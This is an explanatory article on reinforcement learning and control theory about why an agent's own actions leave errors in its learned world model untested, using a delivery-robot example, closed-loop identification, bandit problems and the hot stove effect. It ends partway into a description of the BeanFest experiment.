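# How an agent's own actions hide or expose errors in its world model

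## A world model learned from the agent's own actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Many agents contain a world model, which is a component that predicts what will follow each action in each situation. A chess program can get a complete model from the rules of the game. But nobody can tell a delivery robot in an office building in advance how often a given door sticks or how its wheels behave on a wet ramp, so it must estimate these things from the trips it happens to make. Its behaviour therefore determines which errors in the model can come to light. An error about a route the robot uses every day will soon show up, while an error about a route it avoids may never do so.

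Definitions of a world model vary. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes the core of a world model as a function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), counts anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond, including the next reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A model may predict a single outcome or give a probability to each possible one. It can also leave out a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that it predict the information that matters for decisions.

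A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, which may be fixed or partly random. A planner is an agent, or part of one, that searches for the actions its model predicts will do best. Planning can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In a 47-square maze that Sutton and Barto use as a test, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 runs to come close to the best route, while one that also rehearsed 50 imagined steps in its model for every real step needed about three. But the search can also settle on a policy because the model is wrong about it. This fault is called model exploitation.

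Some agents can defer to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that chooses actions in the agent's place. The delivery robot, for example, might defer to a porter who can steer it by remote control. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) pairs a mentor with a pessimistic agent, one that ranks policies by their worst outcome among the models it still finds plausible, and concludes that such an agent can at least match the mentor's performance. An agent that defers needs a rule for when to do so. A trigger is a rule that starts deference when a check on the model gives a certain result.

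### The loop of acting and checking

Sutton (1990) described Dyna, an early design that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Most later designs also alternate between the two.

For the robot, one turn of the loop is one trip. Its policy picks a route, and before it sets off it stores what the model predicts, say an 80% chance of arriving by the corridor. It drives, and records the situation, the action and the result. It then refits the model to everything recorded so far. Gammelli and colleagues give the simplest version of this step, in which the agent picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

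$$\sum_{(x_t,\,u_t,\,r_t,\,x_{t+1})\in\mathcal{D}} \left\| p_\theta(x_t,u_t)-x_{t+1} \right\|^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward, $p_\theta(x_t,u_t)$ the model's prediction of the next state, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of recorded steps. A prediction check then compares the model's past predictions with what the robot observed. For example, it tests whether the robot arrived on about 80% of the trips to which the model gave an 80% chance of arrival. The robot then chooses again using the refitted model.

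Neither the procedure of Gammelli and colleagues nor the Dyna-Q algorithm in Sutton and Barto's chapter lists checking predictions against outcomes as a separate step. This check needs the predictions made before each trip, because a model's fit to outcomes it was refitted on is a poor test of its accuracy.

The model is fitted only to recorded steps, so its prediction for a route the robot has never taken depends on the designer's initial assumptions or on the route's resemblance to ones the robot has taken. In Dyna-Q, for example, the model is a table. Each real step fills in the entry for one state and one action, and the algorithm plans only with filled entries.

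Coverage is how often the available data include a given situation and action. Gammelli and colleagues say their simple procedure works for fairly well-behaved systems when the data guarantee enough coverage and the learned model is accurate enough to plan with. The agent's own policy often limits coverage. In discussing how agents learn the value of actions, Gammelli and colleagues also point out that a policy that always does the same thing in a given state yields no information about the alternatives. So the same model can be excellent in some situations and worthless in others. An on-path error is an error in situations that the agent's policy reaches, and an off-path error is one in situations it does not reach. These labels depend on the policy as well as the model, so an off-path error becomes an on-path one if the policy changes to reach that situation.

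### How a forecaster differs

A weather forecaster's predictions, by contrast, do not affect her data. Whether she announces a 10% or a 90% chance of rain, the rain gauge will show the same reading, and she can check her forecast against it. Much of machine learning developed around this case. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, notes that the field's standard formulation assumes a source of data that predictions cannot affect. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, similarly divide research on learning by whether the learner's actions influence the statistical properties of the data. Statisticians have done most of the work on data the learner does not influence (exogenous data), and economists have done most of the work on data the learner does influence (endogenous data).

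Some forecasts change what they predict, a problem that is easy to confuse with the robot's. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the activity it described. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the modern form as a cycle, in which a deployed model's predictions influence the environment and so change the data on which its owners later retrain it. The robot, however, predicts what will happen *if* it takes the bridge, and making that prediction does not change the bridge.

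*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates the two problems with a stylised example based on forecasts of Covid-19 cases. Suppose the authorities intervene whenever the forecast probability of a surge exceeds one half, and a surge always happens without intervention and never happens with it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one triggers the intervention that prevents the surge, and a low one leads to no intervention, so the surge happens. But a pair of conditional forecasts, one of a certain surge without intervention and one of no surge with it, is correct, and neither forecast changes whether its own prediction is true.

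But the authorities then intervene every time, so the forecast of what would happen if they did nothing is never tested. That forecast is true in the example, but the record would look the same if it were false. Conditioning on the action removes the forecast's influence on its target, but it does not solve the problem of untested actions.

### Too little data, noise and misspecification

When a model's predictions are poor, the fault can lie in three places, and more experience helps with only one of them.

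The simplest source of error is too little data. Suppose the robot has used a new goods lift three times and arrived each time. A lift that works on 95% of rides would complete all three 86% of the time, but one that works on only 60% would still do so 22% of the time. Three rides therefore cannot rule out the less reliable lift, though fifty would come close to settling which it is.

More data can't remove uncertainty that comes from noise. If a door jams at random on one trip in ten, a thousand trips will give the robot a precise estimate of that rate but won't help it predict the next jam. Such randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and even a perfect model of the door would have it.

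Misspecification means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider. Suppose a robot climbs a ramp successfully on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, and wet and dry days are equally common. The robot's camera shows whether the ramp is wet, but every hypothesis in its model gives the ramp the same success rate in all weather. With enough trips the robot will settle on 70%, which is wrong for both wet and dry days, and further trips will only make it more certain of that figure. The opposite assumption, that the true environment is among the hypotheses, is called realizability. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) notes that this assumption often fails in real tasks because no model in the class explains the true dynamics perfectly.

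An agent could try to guard against all this by estimating how uncertain it is. The usual way is to keep many hypotheses in play and watch how far they disagree. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a prior weight $p(\theta)$ and, after seeing data $\mathcal{D}$, reweights it by how well it predicted them:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

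Disagreement among the hypotheses that keep substantial weight then measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data. But a hypothesis outside the set has no prior weight in the formula, and no amount of evidence can give it any. The hypotheses inside the set can come to agree while all of them are wrong.

The ramp shows where the error goes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, discuss the most common way to split the variance of a prediction $\hat{y}$ for a situation $x$:

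$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(\hat y\mid x,\theta)\right]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\!\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat y\mid x,\theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

If a successful climb scores 1 and a failure scores 0, then after a thousand climbs the surviving hypotheses all have success rates close to 0.70. The epistemic term is about 0.0002, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points. The actual error is 20 points, because the estimate is too low on dry days and too high on wet ones. The noise term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the true noise averages 0.17, the mean of 0.09 on dry days and 0.25 on wet ones. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error, which comes from the robot's misspecified model but is counted as noise.

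Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a set of networks on artificial data that had almost no noise in one region, but where the underlying curve was hard to learn. The networks failed to fit the curve in that region. They overestimated the noise there, and their disagreement with one another, which should have revealed the error, stayed low. The training method had kept the networks from learning a curve they could in principle represent, so this was not misspecification in the strict sense. Jiménez and colleagues think this kind of bias deserves more attention than misspecification in deep learning, because large networks can approximate almost any function. The distinction makes little difference for an agent that relies on its own uncertainty estimate, because the estimate leaves out both kinds of bias.

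Definitions differ on whether misspecification counts as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) includes it as a systematic component that remains even with infinite data. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) reports that the most common practice is to ignore it, which limits epistemic uncertainty to what more data could resolve within the chosen hypotheses. The narrower sense is the useful one for an agent because it matches what the agent can compute.

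### The corridor and the bridge

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the far side of a site by a corridor or a bridge. It has used the corridor so often that it knows the success rate is 80%. It has never used the bridge, but its model still predicts a success rate for it. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives and 0 for each that doesn't.

| | Corridor, known | Bridge, model | Bridge, truth | Route chosen |
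|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 80% | 95% | 30% | Bridge |
| Case B | 80% | 50% | 95% | Corridor |

Suppose the robot is a simple reward maximiser that always takes the route with the higher predicted success on the current trip. It never takes an action just to learn about its model. In case A, it predicts 95% success for the bridge and 80% for the corridor, so it takes the bridge, and parcels start to go missing. In case B, it predicts 50% for the bridge and 80% for the corridor, so it takes the corridor. It learns about the corridor from that trip but nothing about the bridge, so it makes the same comparison on every later trip and never tries the bridge, although the bridge is the better route. Economists call such a belief self-confirming because it leads to actions whose results never contradict it, even though it is wrong about other actions.

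Sutton and Barto report two experiments in which they changed a maze partway through. In one, they blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The agents' models still showed the short path as open, so the agents tried it, failed, and found the longer path after some wandering. In the other, they left the old path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Two of the three agents they tested never found the shortcut.

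In case B, a prediction check will reveal no errors. The model gives each corridor trip an 80% chance of delivering its parcel, and about 800 parcels arrive over a thousand trips. The model's estimate for the bridge is off by 45 percentage points, but the check can't detect this because there are no bridge trips to check. The robot still relies on that estimate every morning when it decides to avoid the bridge. Even for actions the agent does take, a good record can mean less than it seems to. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions influence outcomes, they can match the observed frequencies exactly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

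## What a check of past predictions can and cannot see

In case B, the robot's prediction check misses the error about the bridge. Whether a check can detect an error depends on how often the agent encounters it and how wrong the model is when it does. A short derivation shows that these two quantities multiply.

### How evidence against a model builds up

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of whether the robot's record better supports the true model or the robot's own. It is the probability of the whole record under the true model divided by its probability under the robot's model. A ratio of 20 means the record was 20 times as likely under the true model as under the robot's.

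A record is a sequence of situations and actions. Under any model $p$, its probability is

$$\mu(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\mu(s_1)$ is the chance of the starting situation, $h_t$ is everything the robot has recorded by time $t$, and $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the chance that its policy then picks action $a_t$. The robot chooses from its record alone, so the factors $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same under both models and cancel in the ratio. Taking logarithms turns what remains into a sum with one term per step:

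$$\log\frac{P^*(\text{record})}{\hat P(\text{record})}=\sum_t\log\frac{p^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

where $p^*$ is the true model and $\hat p$ the robot's.

For a given situation and action, the expected size of a term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true outcomes and the predicted ones. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over outcomes $o$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_o P(o)\log\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

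The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7. If a model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and a single occurrence refutes the model.

Grouping the steps by situation and action gives the expected evidence per step:

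$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the fraction of steps in the true environment on which the policy meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves the version for a whole run, with the expected number of visits in place of the fraction. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the form for a process whose next state depends only on its present one, for which $n$ steps yield $n$ times the average divergence, plus one term for the starting state.

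If the policy never reaches an error, $d^{\pi}$ is zero there and the error contributes nothing, however large it is. No cleverer check can get round this. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also state a general inequality that applies to any alarm computed from the record. If the alarm goes off with probability $\beta$ when the model is wrong and $\alpha$ when it is right, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\text{total expected evidence}.$$

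When the evidence is zero, $\beta$ must equal $\alpha$. So if the robot never crosses the bridge, the alarm is equally likely to go off whether the robot's estimate of the bridge is right or wrong, and the absence of an alarm is no evidence either way.

### The bridge in numbers

A crossing has two outcomes, so the divergence between a true success rate $p$ and a predicted rate $q$ is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

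In case A, the model predicts a 95% chance that a parcel arrives, but the true chance is 30%, so each crossing gives an expected 1.50 nats of evidence against the model. A likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to 3.0 nats, so the expected evidence reaches that threshold after about two crossings, or about 200 trips if the robot crosses once in every 100. The average run needs about three crossings to pass the threshold because the evidence comes in large steps. A lost parcel multiplies the ratio by 14 and an arrival cuts it to about a third, so at least two parcels must be lost.

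In case B the model predicts a 50% chance of arrival and the true chance is 95%. Each crossing yields only 0.49 nats of evidence on average, so the expected evidence reaches the threshold after about six crossings, though five arrivals in a row would be enough. But the simple reward maximiser never crosses, so its evidence stays at zero.

A small error on a busy route can take longer to show than a large one on a quiet route. Suppose the model's estimate for the corridor is 78% and the true value is 80%. Each corridor trip yields about 0.0012 nats, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 2,500 trips. That is more than ten times as long as the bridge error takes to show in case A with one crossing in 100.

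All these figures make the check look more powerful than it is, because they come from comparing the robot's model with the true one, which the robot doesn't have. At best, it has a set of rival hypotheses. If the true one is among them but starts with only 1% of the weight, the robot may need another 4.6 nats of evidence, or about three more crossings in case A. If the true one is not among them, the robot can only compare wrong models with each other.

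Many checks also discard information. Suppose the robot in case A crosses once in 100 trips but compares only its overall arrival rate with the model's overall prediction. The model predicts 80.15%, and the true rate is 79.5%. This difference is so small that reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 takes roughly 23,000 trips, instead of the 200 it takes when crossings are checked separately.

A model can be tested without specifying a rival model. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer, 2019) gives a procedure that uses one long run to decide whether its source matches a known reference process or differs from it by at least a set amount. The amount of data needed depends only on the reference process, especially on how rarely it visits its rarest state. The reference process must also be able to reach all of its states. If the bridge is one of the states, a model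 of the robot under a policy that never takes the bridge does not meet this condition.

### How feedback hides an error

An error can stay hidden in places the robot doesn't go, and also in situations the robot encounters all day if it always responds to them in the same way.

Let $x$ be the robot's distance in centimetres from the centre line of the corridor, and $u$ the steering correction it makes. Apart from small random disturbances, its next position is

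$$x'=ax+bu .$$

Suppose the robot always steers by the rule $u=-Kx$, where a larger gain $K$ means firmer steering. Then $x'=(a-bK)x$. If the robot only ever drives with one gain, we can learn only $a-bK$ from its record, however long it drives.

Take $K=2$. The true values are $a=1.2$ and $b=0.4$, so $a-bK$ is 0.4, and a robot 10 cm off centre will be 4 cm off at the next step. A false model with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$ also gives 0.4. The two models make identical predictions at every step, so the evidence between them is zero. But they disagree about what would happen with a different gain:

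| Gain $K$ | True $a-bK$ | False model's $a-bK$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

According to the false model, the robot would drift back to the centre even with its steering off ($K=0$), because each deviation would shrink by 40% a step. In reality each deviation would grow by 20% a step, so a 10 cm deviation would reach about 62 cm after ten steps. The evidence formula already allows for this, because it sums over pairs of situations and actions, and the robot visits many positions but takes only one action in each.

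Control engineers worked out the general theory in the 1970s. They call a system closed-loop when a controller sets its input from its output, and they call estimating a system's equations from data identification. Factories often could not remove their controllers for an experiment, for safety or production reasons, so engineers had to identify many systems in closed loop. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identification to succeed when the feedback is fixed, linear and free of noise. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, surveyed the field and gave an example equivalent to the steering robot. They point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help.

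The reason is easiest to see by rewriting the steering rule as $u+2x=0$. Since this expression is always zero, one can add any multiple $c$ of it to the robot's equation without changing a single recorded position:

$$x'=ax+bu+c\,(u+2x)=(a+2c)\,x+(b+c)\,u .$$

With $c=-0.3$, this turns the true model into the false one. Gustavsson and colleagues use the same method for systems with longer memory, also adding multiples of past inputs and outputs. Following earlier work by Bohlin, they conclude that engineers cannot in general tell from the record whether their experiment could identify the system. Engineers need to know in advance how many past steps the true equation involves.

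Several things break the tie:

- The robot can change its gain. At $K=1$ a robot 10 cm off centre moves to 8 cm, while the false model predicts 5 cm. The two gains together give two equations, $a-2b=0.4$ and $a-b=0.8$, whose only solution is the true pair. Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitably different controllers are enough for any linear system with one input and one output.
- Someone can add a varying signal to the steering that does not depend on $x$, which is a form of probing. Random errors in the steering serve the same purpose if the robot records what the wheels actually did. With an independent signal on every input, identification succeeds whatever the feedback.
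- The controller can respond with a delay or use a more complicated rule. If the robot steers by its previous position instead of its present one, the equation becomes $x_{t+1}=ax_t-bKx_{t-1}$. The record then shows the two coefficients separately.
- Outside knowledge can supply one of the numbers. If the designer has measured $a$, the record fixes $b$.

The problem comes from following a single, unchanging feedback rule, not from feedback itself. Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975), in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*, showed that when engineers must keep the variance of a system's output below a set limit, experiments with feedback can give more accurate estimates than experiments without it. The controller holds the output steady, which leaves room for larger test signals.

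A hidden error matters if it would change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designer weights the squared deviation at 6.5 and the squared steering effort at 1. Then $K=2$ is exactly the best gain for the true system, while the best gain for the false model is about 0.53. So a robot that already steers as well as possible collects data that cannot distinguish the two models, even though their best gains differ. If it adopted the false model and reset its gain to 0.53, the error would show at once, because a robot 10 cm off centre would move to 9.9 cm instead of the predicted 5.5 cm.

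*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turns this into a general condition. It starts from a known approximate model and calls a small change to that model invisible if the system would behave the same under the model's best controller. Regret measures how much worse a learner performs than a controller that knows the true system from the start. If every invisible change also leaves the best controller unchanged, the worst-case regret near the approximate model need grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Otherwise it must grow with the square root. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the two are about 14 and 1,000. The steering robot falls into the square-root class when both $a$ and $b$ are unknown. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) had already ruled out logarithmic growth for systems of this kind, because the learner has to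 explore substantially.

### Bursting

An adaptive controller re-estimates its model as it runs and adjusts its gain to match. Changing the gain should help distinguish between models that make the same predictions under a fixed gain. But good control also shrinks the deviations needed to tell them apart.

If the random disturbances have a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence at one step is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two models' predictions. At $K=1$ the gap for the steering robot is $0.3x$, so the evidence grows with the square of the deviation $x$. A step taken 1 mm from the centre line gives one ten-thousandth as much evidence as a step taken 10 cm from it.

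Long spells of good control can therefore lead to the following cycle. The robot stays so close to the centre that uneven flooring and sensor errors swamp the effects of steering. The estimator fits these disturbances, and its values for $a$ and $b$ start to wander. The gain wanders with them. Once it falls below 0.5, the true $a-bK$ exceeds 1 and deviations grow instead of shrinking. The larger deviations then supply plenty of evidence, so the estimates recover and the robot returns to the centre, where the evidence dries up again. Engineers call these outbreaks bursts. (A related fault is turn-off, in which a cautious controller reduces its actions because it is unsure of their effects, and so stops learning about them.)

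Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, connected bursts with a lack of persistent excitation, which means enough variation in the signals, in every stretch of time, to pin down every parameter. One can write this as a condition on the vector $w$ of measured signals:

$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\top}d\tau\;\ge\;\delta I\qquad\text{for some fixed }T,\ \delta>0\text{ and all later }t .$$

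For the steering robot, $w=(x,u)$. When $K=2$, $w$ always points along $(1,-2)$, so the condition fails. The difference between the false model and the true one is $(-0.6,-0.3)$. This is perpendicular to $(1,-2)$, so it doesn't affect the predictions.

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows how large a burst can get for a wide class of estimators. While the signals are weak, even an arbitrarily small disturbance can lead these estimators to wrong parameters. If a strong signal then arrives in the wrong direction, the worst-case prediction error is roughly the size of the signal times the greatest distance between the true parameters and any others the estimator allows. Shrinking the disturbance towards zero does not reduce this error. Tsakalis constructs the signals deliberately to produce a burst, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it does.

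The same paper shows that bursts can occur without a disturbance if the system itself slowly changes. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down during a quiet spell. The true $a$ and $b$ change, but the robot deviates and steers too little for the estimator to detect it, so the error shows up only when a strong signal returns. One common remedy is a dead zone, a rule that stops the estimator from updating when its errors are small. It gives some protection when the true parameters are fixed, but Tsakalis proves that it cannot guarantee small errors when the parameters drift.

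Anderson (2005) argues more generally in a later review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. Switching to a controller that an adaptive algorithm recommends may therefore make the system unstable. In the steering example, the two models differ in $a-bK$ by $0.6-0.3K$. The false model is exact at $K=2$ and good enough at $K=1.9$, but its error grows steadily as the gain falls. Accurate predictions at one gain thus support small changes in gain much better than large ones.

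### Models learned from somebody else's logs

Many designers fit a world model to logs that another policy produced. A skilled operator's log can have the same problem as the steering robot's, because a good operator chooses actions to suit the situation. A standard fitting method may then attribute the effect of the situation to the action, a distortion statisticians call selection bias.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a ball that a controller tries to keep at height 62.5. At each step the ball moves by the size of the push, plus noise. The controller's push $a$ is one fifteenth of the distance to the target, plus a small random part, so the ball gets its strongest upward pushes when it is far below the target. The log therefore shows large upward pushes followed by low positions. A model can fit the log quite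 well by predicting the next height as $62.5-14a$, which implies that one more unit of upward push would lower the ball by 14 units, when it would actually raise it by one.

There is little evidence against this model because, under the controller's rule, the two predictions differ by exactly 15 times the random part of the push. If the controller had no randomness, they would agree at every step.

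Gustavsson and colleagues had warned of a similar confusion in 1976. Methods that only correlate a system's input with its output, without requiring causes to come before effects, can return the inverse of the controller's rule instead of the system's behaviour. In both cases the model represents the operator's response to the world as the world's response to the operator.

Chen and colleagues studied data from a large food-delivery platform that pays couriers allowances to work in particular periods. Its staff tend to raise the allowance when couriers are scarce, so a model fitted to the platform's log in the ordinary way predicted that larger allowances would *reduce* the supply of couriers. A planner using this model would have cancelled every allowance. The model fitted the log well, but the researchers recognised the error because they already knew that larger allowances should increase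 supply.

Their remedy is to train the model on reweighted data. If the designer wants accurate predictions for a policy $\beta$, and the log comes from a policy $\mu$, each record gets the weight

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\beta}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

so that situations and actions count as often as they would under $\beta$. The designer usually doesn't know which policies a planner will later consider. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a policy on which the current model predicts worst, train the model to do better on it, and repeat. Since they have no fresh data from such policies, their practical algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the weights using networks that learn to tell recorded transitions from the model's own.

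GALILEO was tested on artificial control tasks with varying amounts of randomness in the logged actions. Its response curves ran in the right direction in every task. When the noise in the actions was 0.05 or less, almost all the competing methods gave curves that ran in the opposite direction to the true ones. With noise between 0.2 and 1, a simpler reweighting method also did well.

GALILEO, a method for training world models, was compared with other methods on three simulated walking and running robots. The models were trained on logs from one mediocre policy and tested on logs from others. All of them fitted the training logs well, and ordinary fitting sometimes had slightly lower error there than GALILEO. On the other policies' logs, GALILEO was more accurate, and the other methods' errors grew as training went on. Checking predictions against the original policy's logs could therefore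 have ranked the models in the wrong order.

The difference carried over to planning. Chen and colleagues used each model to search for a good policy over short runs of 10 to 40 steps, and scored the policies on a scale where 100 matched a policy trained in the simulator itself. GALILEO averaged 51.1 and ordinary fitting averaged 21.1. But every method failed on one of the three robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, which stood still or moved backwards. Over the usual 1,000 steps, none of the models produced a reasonable policy for any robot.

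The evidence from the food-delivery platform is more direct because it includes actions that did not follow the staff's usual rule. GALILEO's curves rose with the allowance, and data from randomised trials supported its ranking of where allowances would help most. In live tests in six cities, a policy planned with the model improved courier supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points over the platform's existing policy.

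Reweighting cannot work for an action that the logged policy never took in a given situation, because the denominator of the weight is zero and there is no record to reweight. Chen and colleagues assume in their definition that every action had some chance of being taken in every situation. Their method can extract a lot from slight variation in a log, but the steering robot's log at $K=2$ has none, because each position fixes the action exactly.

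## Why undue pessimism is corrected less often than undue optimism

The robot overrates the bridge in case A and so tests it by crossing, but it underrates the bridge in case B and so never crosses it. An agent that simply acts on its estimates will therefore correct undue optimism more often than undue pessimism.

Suppose the 95% estimate in case A is weighted as if it came from 20 earlier crossings, 19 of them successful. If two of the next seven parcels arrive, the estimate drops to 21/27, or 78%, and the robot goes back to the corridor. A crossing delivers half a parcel less on average than a corridor trip, so the robot delivers about 3.5 fewer parcels over the seven crossings. In case B the robot forgoes only 0.15 of a parcel per trip, but it does so on every trip, for a total of 150 parcels over a thousand trips.

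The correction in case A is only partial. The robot stops crossing the bridge as soon as it looks slightly worse than the corridor, so its estimate for the bridge stays at 78% when the true rate is 30%. This does no harm while the corridor's rate is 80%. If that fell to 70%, the robot would return to the bridge and start learning about it again.

### Giving up on the better option

The robot in case B starts with a low estimate, but bad luck can also produce one. The standard setting for studying this is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

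Suppose the corridor delivers a known 80% and the bridge actually delivers 90%. The robot tries the bridge first and keeps using it as long as its average there is at least 80%. A loss in the first four crossings, which happens 34% of the time, lowers the average to 75% or less, and the robot leaves for good. Including later losses, the probability that it abandons the bridge is 4/9, or about 44%.

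The 4/9 comes from a running total that rises by 1 with each arrival and falls by 4 with each loss, with the robot leaving when the total drops below zero. The total rises by 0.5 per crossing on average. Because it never rises by more than 1 at a time, this average equals the probability that it stays above zero from the first crossing on, by a standard result for random walks. Staying above zero requires an arrival on the first crossing, which has probability 0.9, and then a total that never drops below its new level. The probability of never dropping below the starting level is therefore 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, so the robot eventually leaves with probability 4/9.

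If the bridge's true rate were 70%, the robot's average would eventually fall below 80%, and the robot would leave. This rule therefore always corrects an overrated bridge, but it also abandons a better one almost half the time.

The rule is crude, but a better one does not remove the problem entirely. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's choice of price as a bandit problem and showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy for choosing from a finite set of prices may never learn the full truth about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning, and later work extended the result to much wider sets of choices.

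An optimal policy can leave a mistake in place because an agent may lose more reward by testing a belief than it expects to gain from the information. If the agent discounts the future, that gain is limited. Suppose the robot knows that the bridge delivers either 95% or 30% of parcels, assigns probability $q$ to the better rate, and values each trip 1% less than the one before. Crossing once loses $0.5-0.65q$ of a parcel on average compared with the corridor. Even if one crossing revealed the bridge's true rate, the robot could gain at most 0.15 of a parcel on each later trip, and only if the bridge is good. Those gains are worth about $14.9q$ parcels today, which is less than the expected loss whenever $q$ is below about 3.2%.

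If a robot starts at $q=50\%$ and loses two parcels in a row, $q$ drops to about 0.5%, so the robot should stop. A good bridge loses the first two parcels one time in 400, so the optimal policy gives up on a good bridge at least that often, and the robot never finds out that the bridge was good. A more patient robot would need a longer run of losses to give up, but with any fixed discount rate, some run is long enough to make it stop.

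### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The image is of a cat that jumped on a hot stove once and would never jump even on a cold one, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change. An option with variable results is more likely to do badly on the first few tries than a steady option with the same average, so a learner who repeats what worked will drop the variable option more often and look risk-averse, even without any distaste for risk.

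They found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise, or when the learner recalls past results less reliably, because a bad start is then less likely to make the learner give up on an option. But the same changes also make the learner persist longer with options that are poor.

The effect appears even if an agent only samples an option less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and finally averages all the samples. This final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

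If the first two samples average +1, the ten new ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts shift the final average more. Denrell proves that this bias appears for any payoff distribution when the size of the second sample strictly increases with the first average. The bias reverses if the learner samples *more* after a bad start, as an inspector might by returning to the restaurants that did worst.

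A Bayesian learner avoids part of this bias because it gives a small sample less weight. Denrell shows that the average belief of many such learners equals the average value of the options they drew from. But when the prior and payoffs are normal and a higher first belief leads to a larger second sample, most of the learners end up slightly below that average, offset by a few far above it. Learners with a bad start mostly stay low because they get little new information, while those with a good start get a lot, which moves some of them far up and brings others down below the average.

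When an estimate is an average, its bias fades as long as the learner keeps sampling. If the learner drops an option altogether, it gets no more samples of that option, so the estimate stays the same.

### People who learn only about what they choose

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the mechanism with a computer game called BeanFest, in which players chose whether to eat beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean raised a player's energy by 10 points, and eating a bad one lowered it by 10. Players who refused a bean did not find out whether it was good or bad. Players saw each of 36 beans three times, and afterwards classified beans as good or bad without feedback.

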